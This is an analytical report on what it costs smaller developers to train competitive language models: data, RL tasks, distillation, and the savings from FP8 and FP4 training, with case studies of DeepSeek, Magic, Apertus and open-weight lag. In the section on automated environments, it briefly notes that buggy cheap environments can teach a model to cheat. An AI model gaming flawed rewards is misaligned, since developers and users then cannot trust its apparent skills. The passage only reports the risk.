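Most open text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it contains about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, a newcomer could train on 13 to 52 trillion tokens without repeating any. The archive may become less complete, since more website owners are asking AI companies not to crawl their sites.

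A newcomer worried about copyright can use smaller collections. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, list three that contain only public-domain or openly licensed text: the Open License Corpus, Common Corpus and Common Pile. Each has hundreds of billions to trillions of words but covers a mix of subjects quite different from the web's.

Other groups have used machine translation to produce text in languages that have little of it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, and *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes 2.6 trillion in 22 Indian languages. These corpora contain less information than their size suggests. In MultiSynt/MT, the text in all 36 languages comes from the same 155 million English documents and averages about 130 billion tokens per language.

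NVIDIA, which gains from every new chip customer, gives away much of its own data. The Indian-language corpus consists of documents translated from Nemotron-CC v2, one of NVIDIA's English datasets. With Ultra, NVIDIA released 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub, several sets of synthetic legal and factual text, and data for the later stages of training.

Downloading text is only the start of the work. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model whose developers spent more time building the corpus than training. They ended up with 39 billion unique tokens and trained on 50 billion, counting repeats. At the BF16 prices used earlier, a run of that size costs about $2,300. A 1.59-fold speed-up would save $840 but would not shorten the work of building the corpus.

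The developers saved labour by accepting any openly licensed dataset on Hugging Face without checking how its publisher had made it. They still had to read samples, and they dropped one corpus because it had placeholders where the numbers and English words should have been. They also found very little human writing of some kinds. For example, people had written only about 20 million of the 1.35 billion training tokens of Tamil in Latin letters.

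### What better data does

Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model. NVIDIA tested several datasets this way while preparing Ultra. To test the legal data, the engineers took a partly trained copy of Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active) at 14.9 trillion tokens. They trained it for another 100 billion tokens on a high-quality mixture, then tested it on more than 100 tasks from LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark.

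In the second experiment, a language model turned factual statements from Wikipedia into questions, and the engineers added the questions during the last 100 billion tokens of Nano's training. In the third, they added synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of public test sets.

| Data added | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal datasets | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Fact-seeking questions | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.24 | 50.16 |
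| Synthetic test-style questions | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| | Mathematics average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

These gains are large for such short runs. Training Nano on 100 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $5,400 at the BF16 prices used earlier. Changing the number format could not add ten points to a model's LegalBench score.

Some of the improvement may come from practising the types of question on the test. One of the legal datasets has LegalBench in its name, and others involve classifying contract clauses or the function of a paragraph in a judgment. The fact-seeking data included multiple-choice questions, and NVIDIA had converted SimpleQA to multiple choice, which makes the scores not comparable with ordinary SimpleQA results. NVIDIA says it kept test questions out of the third dataset, but a model can get better at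 a format without learning much about the subject. The small gain on MMLU-Pro may be a better guide to how much the model learned than the large gain on GPQA.

Developers improve ordinary web text in three main ways. The first is filtering, in which they score each document with a small model and discard the worst. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Marion and colleagues in which models did best when trained on only 10% of the original text. Reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so scoring all of Common Crawl would cost about $78,000 with a model of 100 million parameters and $2.3 million with one that has 3 billion active parameters.

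A developer can also have a language model rewrite web pages. Synthetic web text made up about 33% of the first 15 trillion tokens of Ultra's training data and 26% of the last 5 trillion, for a total of 6.2 trillion tokens, counting repeats. If a model with 22 billion active parameters wrote all of them, it would use 0.27 yottaFLOP, or 4% of the compute for Ultra's pretraining. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so this might cost $3 million rather than the $0.8 million that the same amount of compute would cost in training.

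The third method is to change the mixture during the run. NVIDIA used the first 15 trillion tokens to cover many subjects and the last 5 trillion to concentrate on its best text. In the second phase, it dropped medium-quality web pages, used fewer rewritten versions of them, and kept only the better PDF files while raising their share of the text from 4.9% to 13.2%. This doesn't raise the cost of the run itself, and a developer needs its best material for only a quarter of the training. Legal text made up 0.1% of the second phase, or about 5 billion tokens.

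All three methods take skilled labour. When NVIDIA's language model had trouble recognising certain types of contract clause, for example, the engineers wrote longer instructions based on the handbook for human labellers. But a newcomer can download the results of that work.

### What the text would cost if writers were paid

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about 0.2 cents a word. For every model, the data would cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

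The same method gives a data cost of $34 billion for Ultra's 20 trillion tokens, if we assume that people wrote all of them and that each token averages 0.8 words. Ultra's pretraining would cost about $20 million at BF16 prices. A 1.59-fold speed-up would save $7 million of that, which is tiny compared with the data cost.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept their assumptions low. Their method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while the 15th edition actually cost $32 million, excluding printing. But they price the text as if each developer had to commission all of it again. A writer can sell the same article to many developers, so a market price could be much lower. Their argument is about what companies owe, and nobody is proposing to collect $34 billion from a follower, but their estimates show which companies could survive a strict rule on paying for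 data. For eight of the ten companies they examined, the data would cost more than 10% of a year's revenue, and for three of those it would cost more than a full year's revenue.

In practice, AI developers pay a few large owners for data, through licensing agreements with publishers such as Wiley and Vox Media and platforms such as Reddit and Shutterstock. Other owners have sued AI companies. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, under a settlement that received final approval in July 2026. If these books are as long as the 70,000-word novel in Kandpal and Raffel's examples, they contain about 42 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the amount Ultra trained on.

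Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about 9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but fifteen years' spending for a follower with a budget of $100 million a year. A careful newcomer may avoid such a bill. An earlier judge in the case found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal and that Anthropic's fault lay in taking them from pirate websites. Buying one copy of each book at, say, $20 would cost less than $10 million. Other courts may rule differently, since the case is one of dozens that copyright owners have brought (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

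### Tasks and environments

Reinforcement learning requires tasks, a way to score each attempt, and an environment where the model can act, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use these. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but a very complex software task can cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A convincing copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

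Much of this money goes to experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes rates about a hundred times the wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, took in $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of it to contractors.

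These sums are still small compared with what the largest developers spend on computing. Mercor's revenue from all its model-building customers was about 6% of Anthropic's compute bill alone for the same six months, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor has several large competitors, so total spending on data is higher. Barber and Denain mention a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and they compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for R&D compute in 2026.

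Data may take a larger share of a follower's budget. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, an average of $83 million each, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for the most advanced data at only 1 to 2 billion yuan, roughly $150 million to $300 million. The two figures cover different things, and neither comes from company accounts. MiniMax cannot have spent close to the average, because all its costs other than computing and staff came to $86 million in nine months.

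The savings from low precision could help pay for tasks. A company with a $100 million budget that saves $3.8 million on its final runs can buy 1,900 to 19,000 tasks with the savings. It can also buy the same tasks as its rivals if the seller allows it, since exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor wants more Chinese developers as customers.

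The computing used on each task may cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings this to $2,400. If the task costs $1,000, the total is $3,400, and making the computing 1.2 times as fast, as Thinking Machines Lab did, lowers it to $3,000. Mechanize sells tasks and uses this argument to justify high prices for them. A developer that runs its own model probably pays much less than $15 per million tokens, so data makes up more of its total and low precision saves less.

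Money doesn't guarantee good tasks. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of what a user did in an app, and about 10,000 yuan (some $1,500) for a complete piece of work across several programs. Z Finance describes orders that pass through so many subcontractors that the price falls to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, with careful work in the first 5% of the data and padding in the rest. Buyers have started to test each dataset by training models with and without it, and to blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. A newcomer needs spare computing power and experienced staff to run these tests.

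Some data isn't for sale. Barber and Denain point out that the coding company Cursor can build tasks from what its users do, and that OpenAI and Anthropic work with software companies such as Shopify and Benchling. Those partners know their products better than any outside vendor does. A newcomer without users or partners can't get the same material by renting faster chips.

### Turning computing into data

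If a model can write the training data, cheaper computing makes data cheaper too. By the usual rule, a writer with M active parameters uses 2M FLOP to generate a token, and a learner with N uses 6N to train on it. Generation therefore adds a fraction

2M ÷ 6N = M ÷ 3N

to the compute of training on that token. A writer with 3 billion active parameters adds 2% for a learner of Ultra's size, one with 22 billion adds 13%, and one as large as the learner adds a third. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, people would charge $10.6 billion for the 6.2 trillion synthetic web tokens that Ultra used. The $3 million estimated above for a language model is over three thousand times less.

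Extra computing can also get more out of existing text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes two models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 40 billion tokens but limited to 10 billion tokens of original text. Training for the first repeated the text four times, while training for the second used it once, with generated reasoning added. The first model's scores levelled off while the second's kept improving, especially in mathematics. If a model of the same size generated the 30 billion added tokens, the second approach took 25% more compute than the first.

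The method in *Pre-training under infinite compute* reached the same loss as a standard recipe with about a fifth as much data, in part because it limited how much the models memorised their small dataset. But that dataset had only 200 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of what Ultra used, so this result is not enough evidence to expect the same ratio at the frontier.

Automation has gone less far with tasks. *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) mentions AutoEnv, a system whose AI agents write new environments for about $4 each. That is much less than the $200 or more a developer pays for one task, but a cheap environment with mistakes can teach a model to cheat. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many people generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. 硅星人 reports that even in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, 59.4% of a sample of 138 problems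 had serious faults.

Synthetic data also favours the companies with the most chips. If web text runs out, OpenAI can use its larger clusters to generate more text, check more of it and test more data mixtures, and low precision makes all of this cheaper for OpenAI too. Data would then be part of the computing barrier, because getting more of it would depend on computing power.

### Learning from a stronger model

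A follower can save most of this work by training its model on a better model's outputs, which is called distillation. This spares the follower some of the work of discovering how to solve a problem, because the better model's answer already shows one way to do it.

NVIDIA relied heavily on data generated by other companies' models for Ultra. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models generated the fact-seeking questions and much of the legal data. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B supplied worked solutions in mathematics and science, and MiniMax 2.1 supplied examples of how to search for information. NVIDIA also used a public collection of more than 97,000 research sessions by GPT-OSS-120B, after removing sessions whose sources NVIDIA had no clear right to use commercially.

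NVIDIA also trained Ultra using more than ten specialised models that it had trained itself. Ultra attempted a task, and the specialised model for that field provided feedback on each token of the attempt. This feedback contains much more information than a single score at the end, but it requires close access to the specialised model, which NVIDIA had because the models were its own. Someone who can only send questions to Claude and read the replies gets less information.

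Even a model's replies alone are valuable training data, and they are cheap. If each exchange uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses MiniMax of taking from Claude would cost $390,000. The same money would buy 390 expert-written tasks at $1,000 each. Speeding up MiniMax's own training would not lower the price of the exchanges or restore access if Anthropic closed the account.

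OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and they have good reason to enforce the rule. A follower without access to their models can still train on the outputs of open-weight models, as NVIDIA did. On tasks with checkable answers, the follower can also surpass the models it learned from by generating many attempts and keeping only the correct ones. Generating those attempts takes more computing than copying a stronger model's answers, so low precision helps a follower more if it has lost access to the best models.

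## Who has trained strong models with low precision

Several companies outside the largest few have trained strong models partly in 8 or 4 bits. They might have been able to do so in BF16 too, only later and for more money, so these models don't show that low precision made the training possible. It is more useful to compare what each project cost with what it would have cost without low precision.

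### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes about 3.3 yottaFLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that V3 was the first large open model trained using FP8. DeepSeek first tested the format on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the results differed from BF16 by less than 0.25%. During the full run, the engineers never had to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

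The well-known price comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

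The chip-hour figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model of this kind should need 2.5 million chip-hours.

But DeepSeek says the total covers only the official run and excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. The FP8 trials on the two smaller models are therefore missing. Post-training appears to cost almost nothing partly because V3 learned to reason from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the table leaves out the work of developing that model. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (10% to 23%), a $5.6 million run would imply total R&D compute costs of $25 million to $58 million, before salaries and data.

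DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over two thousand. DeepSeek may have had many more chips elsewhere. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei mentioned reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had 50,000 Hopper chips worth about $1 billion. If those reports were right, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 4% of its Hopper chips.

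### What V3 would have cost in BF16

NVIDIA has reportedly said that DeepSeek's FP8 method made training 38% faster than BF16. NVIDIA's published benchmarks don't contain that number, though they make it plausible. NVIDIA measured speed-ups of 1.30 to 1.53 times on H100s, but with a simpler method that uses one scale for a whole matrix. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each 128 × 128 block of weights and each run of 128 input values, which NVIDIA rates as slower. NVIDIA's test models were also all dense, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts.

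A test on V3's own design suggests a smaller gain. Nebius, a cloud company, and the developers of PyTorch trained DeepSeek-V3 models on 256 B200 chips. Improving communication between the experts with DeepEP, software that DeepSeek wrote and released for free, raised throughput by 32% over a BF16 baseline. Adding MXFP8 brought the total gain to 41%, so the number format itself added only about 7% (1.41 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 1.07).

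The table applies each speed-up to the whole of V3's training cost. The last column is for pretraining on the same 2,048 chips.

| Speed-up from FP8 | Basis | Cost in BF16 | Days of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual FP8 run) | | $5.6 million | 54 |
| 1.07 | Nebius, DeepSeek-V3 models on B200 | $6.0 million | 58 |
| 1.30 | NVIDIA, Llama 3 8B on H100 | $7.2 million | 70 |
| 1.38 | Reported NVIDIA figure for DeepSeek's method | $7.7 million | 75 |
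| 1.53 | NVIDIA, Llama 3.1 405B on H100 | $8.5 million | 83 |
| 2 | Ratio of peak rates | $11.2 million | 108 |

None of these rows matches V3's setup exactly. FP8 may have helped V3 more because the H800's links inside a server run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts in FP8 and returned the results in BF16, so each value took 3 bytes for the round trip instead of the 4 it would take if both directions used BF16. On the other hand, Hopper chips such as the H800 can't apply fine-grained scales inside their fast multiplication circuits. They have to pass partial sums to slower general-purpose circuits, which takes time that a Blackwell chip saves.

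DeepSeek's training speed is also evidence against a large gain from FP8. Pretraining took 3.3 yottaFLOP and 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip did about 343 trillion useful operations per second. That is 17% of the FP8 peak and 34% of the BF16 peak. Patel and Nishball's BF16 tests on H100s reached 54% of the BF16 peak for GPT-3. V3 is harder to run because the chips must constantly exchange tokens, and a BF16 version would certainly have fallen short of 54%. Still, good BF16 software reaches V3's speed on easier models.

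If FP8 made training 1.38 times as fast, it saved DeepSeek about $2.1 million and three weeks. DeepSeek could assemble 2,048 chips and spend tens of millions of dollars on research, so it would have trained the model even without FP8.

The mixture-of-experts design saved far more. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per training token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Pretraining the dense model on V3's data would have cost $52 million at the same price per operation. A tenfold difference in cost could well decide who can train such models.

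### Where DeepSeek-V4 uses four bits

DeepSeek-V4 was pretrained in 8 bits. Reports that call it a 4-bit model describe the version that people download. SemiAnalysis lists the base versions, which DeepSeek saved before post-training, as mostly FP8, and the released model as having its experts in FP4.

During post-training, DeepSeek rounds the FP32 master copy of each expert weight to MXFP4, then converts the result to FP8 for multiplication (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). This adapts the model to the coarse weights it will have in deployment, but it doesn't speed up training because the arithmetic runs at the 8-bit rate.

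Converting from 4 bits to 8 usually loses no information. MXFP4 gives every 32 values their own scale, while DeepSeek's FP8 format shares one scale across a 128 × 128 square. For example, a 3 in a block with a scale of 0.25 stands for 0.75, and a 6 in a block with a scale of 2 stands for 12. FP8 can hold both 0.75 and 12 exactly under a single scale of 1 because it has two more exponent bits than FP4. This works as long as the scales of the small blocks within a square don't differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that they didn't. It could therefore keep its existing FP8 training software unchanged.

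Four-bit weights speed up generating attempts for reinforcement learning and save memory when customers use the finished model. DeepSeek notes that on current chips, multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 values has the same peak rate as multiplying two FP8 values, though it could in theory be a third more efficient on future chips.

Without FP4, DeepSeek would have had the same pretrained model but paid more to run it. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That took 9.7 yottaFLOP, which would cost about $29 million at the BF16 prices used earlier. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and took 2.5 yottaFLOP.

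The base version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, although it has about a third as many active parameters and its pretraining took a quarter less compute than V3's. It scores 68.3 against 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, but does worse on some tests, including MATH, with 57.4 against 60.5. DeepSeek used FP8 for both generations, so the improvement must have come from data, model design and a better optimizer.

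V4 was also less stable to train than V3. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers. Low-precision formats handle extreme values worst, but DeepSeek doesn't blame FP8. It capped the values and, when the loss jumped, temporarily used slightly older weights to choose each token's experts. Using the older weights made training about 20% slower, which is as much time as MXFP8 saved in the Olmo-core test, but DeepSeek needed to do it only for short stretches.

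### Magic's base models

Magic, a company that wants to automate programming and AI research, reports training two strong base models at low cost. According to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the first cost about $0.5 million to train and matches V4-Pro's base model, and the second cost about $4 million and beats every open base model Magic tested.

The comparison uses bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

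bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bits per byte is the usual loss in different units. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets us compare models with different tokenizers. At 0.202 bits per byte, a 1,000-byte program contains 202 bits, or about 25 bytes, of information that the model couldn't predict.

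| Unseen text | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Magic, $0.5 million | Magic, $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

Magic fitted curves to its own runs and calculated from them that it needs 1/48 as much compute as V4-Pro to reach the same score on code, 1/45 as much on research papers and 1/127 as much on mathematics.

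Low-precision arithmetic can't account for these ratios. Magic counts compute as 6 × N × D, the number of operations, which is the same in any format. A faster format would lower only the price per operation. The smaller run took about 9.7 ÷ 48 = 0.2 yottaFLOP, so Magic paid roughly $2.5 million per yottaFLOP in that run and about $2 million in the larger one, compared with the BF16 price of $3 million used earlier. Different chips and rental contracts could explain that difference without a change in number format.

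Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes in model architecture, optimizer, training objective and data selection, whose gains multiplied. Its early attempts to train larger models kept failing, so the team decided it first needed a stable base, including low-precision training that worked as well as FP32. An unreliable format would have made it harder to tell whether a failure came from a new idea or from the arithmetic. If the format made the larger run 1.59 times as fast, training without it would have raised the cost from $4 million to $6.4 million, while losing a tenfold gain from the other changes would have raised it to $40 million.

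The headline figures come with several caveats. They apply to base models, before reinforcement learning, and a small advantage in prediction may not carry over to long programming tasks. Magic chose its training data to suit code and AI research and gave less weight to local news, sport and facts about notable people. The saving over V4-Pro ranges from 120 times on computer science papers to 21 times on mathematics papers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the worked solutions in the last row of the table, so scores on that test partly reflect how well a model predicts K3's style.

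The baselines are also out of date. Magic reports a 31-fold saving on code over Kimi K2, but it estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so the saving over K3 would be about 12-fold. That is still very large, and Magic ran the test carefully. It used its own code and code bought from other startups, removed documents that overlapped with its training data, and had the hosting company Fireworks check the rival models' scores.

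The $0.5 million and $4 million figures each cover a single run. They leave out failed attempts, the experiments behind tens of changes, staff, data and any later reinforcement learning. If the two runs used the same share of R&D compute as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, R&D compute would have cost around $47 million in total. A newcomer couldn't repeat the result for $4 million unless it already knew what Magic had learned.

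### Public, non-profit and volunteer projects

Most open models come from companies that release only the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a smaller set of developers that also release their data and code: the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained a national model on public supercomputers.

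The Swiss model, Apertus, is a good test of whether low precision is necessary, because its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in BF16. The table compares it with the companies' models.

| Model | Developer | Main format in pretraining | Compute (yottaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | BF16 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeepSeek | FP8 | 9.7 |
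| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | NVFP4 | 6.6 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public consortium | BF16 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | FP8 | 3.3 |

The consortium had a public supercomputer, so it could use almost twice as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3 without 8-bit arithmetic. But Apertus is a much weaker model than V3. It is dense, so training on each token takes nearly twice as much compute as it does for V3, and its developers used only openly available data. FP8 might have shortened the run by about a quarter, but it would not have closed the gap in quality.

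The Allen Institute's engineers can now train in MXFP8 with the Olmo-core software. The 21% speedup would let a non-profit with a fixed allocation of chip time train on 21% more text, which is useful but doesn't move it into a different class of developer.

Individuals can train much more than they could a few years ago. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours, using eight rented B200s. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, which combines a set of standard language tests. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 0.257, and an earlier hobby model that cost about $1,000 to train on H100s scored 0.310.

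By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the run took 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. V3 took about 2,200 times as much. Each chip did about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second, half of the B200's BF16 peak. NVIDIA's BF16 test on the same chip reached 47% of that peak, so this speed didn't require a low-precision format. The rental price mattered more than the format. Vergnes paid about $2.90 per chip-hour, and at the $10.85 quoted for a B300 in late November, the same hours would have cost $3,700.

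Volunteer networks can use low precision to reduce the data they send between sites. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, has 10 billion parameters and ran on machines that contributors supplied on three continents. Ordinary internet links are far slower than the cables in a data centre, so the software let each site train alone for a while and then exchanged the changes to the weights as 8-bit integers. For 10 billion weights, each exchange is 10 gigabytes instead of 40 in FP32, which takes 80 seconds instead of 320 over a link of 1 gigabit per second. A network like this could multiply in BF16 and still benefit from low-precision exchanges. But the run used only 0.06 yottaFLOP, a fiftieth of V3's compute, and faster exchanges don't make up for having too few chips.

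### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the followers whose training methods are public also publish their weights, so the lag of open-weight models roughly shows how close these followers have come to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days by finding, for each open model, the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

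On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

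Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, up from three in an earlier version of the comparison. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of software tasks, meaning closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with secret ones.

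DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's reasoning three to six months behind the best closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an outside tracker, puts the model 2.2 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index.

### Telling precision apart from other causes

Gundlach and colleagues put growth in the largest developers' effective compute at 14-fold a year. At that rate, the earlier formula for months of growth gives how much of this lag a low-precision speed-up could remove if followers had it and leaders did not.

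| Advantage | Days of lag it could remove |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (from 8 bits to 4, by NVIDIA's figures) | 25 |
| 1.38 (reported figure for DeepSeek's FP8 method) | 45 |
| 1.59 (from 16 bits to 4) | 64 |
| 10 (Magic's claim for its whole recipe) | 318 |

64 days is large compared with a lag of 93 days, but OpenAI and Anthropic can use short formats too, and when both sides use them, the gap in compute doesn't change. The table is more useful for estimating what would happen to a follower that couldn't use them. If Moonshot lost a 1.59-fold speed-up that its American rivals kept, its lag might grow from three months to about five.

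The clearest evidence would come from a company behind the frontier fully training the same large model twice on a fixed budget, once in BF16 and once in a lower-precision format, but nobody is likely to pay for that. The closest comparison is NVIDIA's BF16 branches from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA used to measure quality, not what a smaller company could afford.

The history of the lag offers weaker evidence. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.2 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek pretrained both in FP8, so the format can't explain the change. The largest drop may have come within weeks of V3's release, when DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to V3's base model and released the result as R1 in January 2025. R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around then. The three measures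 use different tests and don't agree well.

Comparing developers doesn't suggest that low precision narrows the gap to the frontier either. Llama 3.1 405B, trained in BF16, was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024, a smaller gap than R1's and smaller than Kimi K3's 95 days. Meta had made up for the slower format with compute. Amazon, which designs its own chips and can afford almost any training run, released a model 175 days behind, so the cost of arithmetic clearly wasn't what held it back.

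The lag also varies with the type of test, which number format does not obviously explain, because rounding affects the same multiplications whatever the text is about. If the lag is twice as long on secret questions as on public ones, a likelier explanation is that followers tune their models to the public tests. Differences in reinforcement learning could explain the longer lag in cybersecurity. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and argues that investment will follow revenue. A follower with few paying customers would therefore get little feedback and little investment.

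Precision would look more important if a follower's budget fell short of the price of the training run it wanted by a factor of no more than about 1.5. As far as anyone can tell, DeepSeek and Magic were not in that position. Precision would also look more important if developers limited to 8-bit chips fell another month or two behind as others moved to 4 bits. American export controls may provide a rough test of this, but they also limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, and a shortage would lengthen the lag in any format.

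## Access to the chips and software that low precision needs

A shorter number format speeds up training only on a chip that has circuits for it. Any other chip has to simulate the format by rounding numbers to 4 bits and multiplying them in BF16. Researchers do this to study rounding errors, but it saves no time. To get the speedup, a developer needs fairly new chips and software that uses them well.

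### Which chips have fast 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

NVIDIA added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in its Hopper generation and 4-bit arithmetic in Blackwell. AMD, Google and Huawei came later.

| Chip | On sale | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | No | No |
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
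| AMD MI355X | 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | Yes | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2023 | No | No |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | Announced | Announced |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | Announced | Announced |

A chip needs more than fast multiplication. Blackwell also applies the block scales inside its multiplication circuits, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds that the chip can round numbers up or down at random while converting them to 4 bits. AMD's newest design has a similar instruction. But Wang and colleagues ran AMD's own MXFP4 experiments on the older MI300X, which can only simulate the format, so the experiments reproduced its rounding errors but not its speed.

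### How long new formats take to spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models released since 2008 and identifies the training format of 272. The two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, were each used in about half of new models in their third year and became the default within five years. On that pattern, FP8 would become standard around 2028. Counting from NVIDIA's 2025 recipe on the same pattern, 4-bit training would be used in half of new models by about 2028 and in most by 2030.

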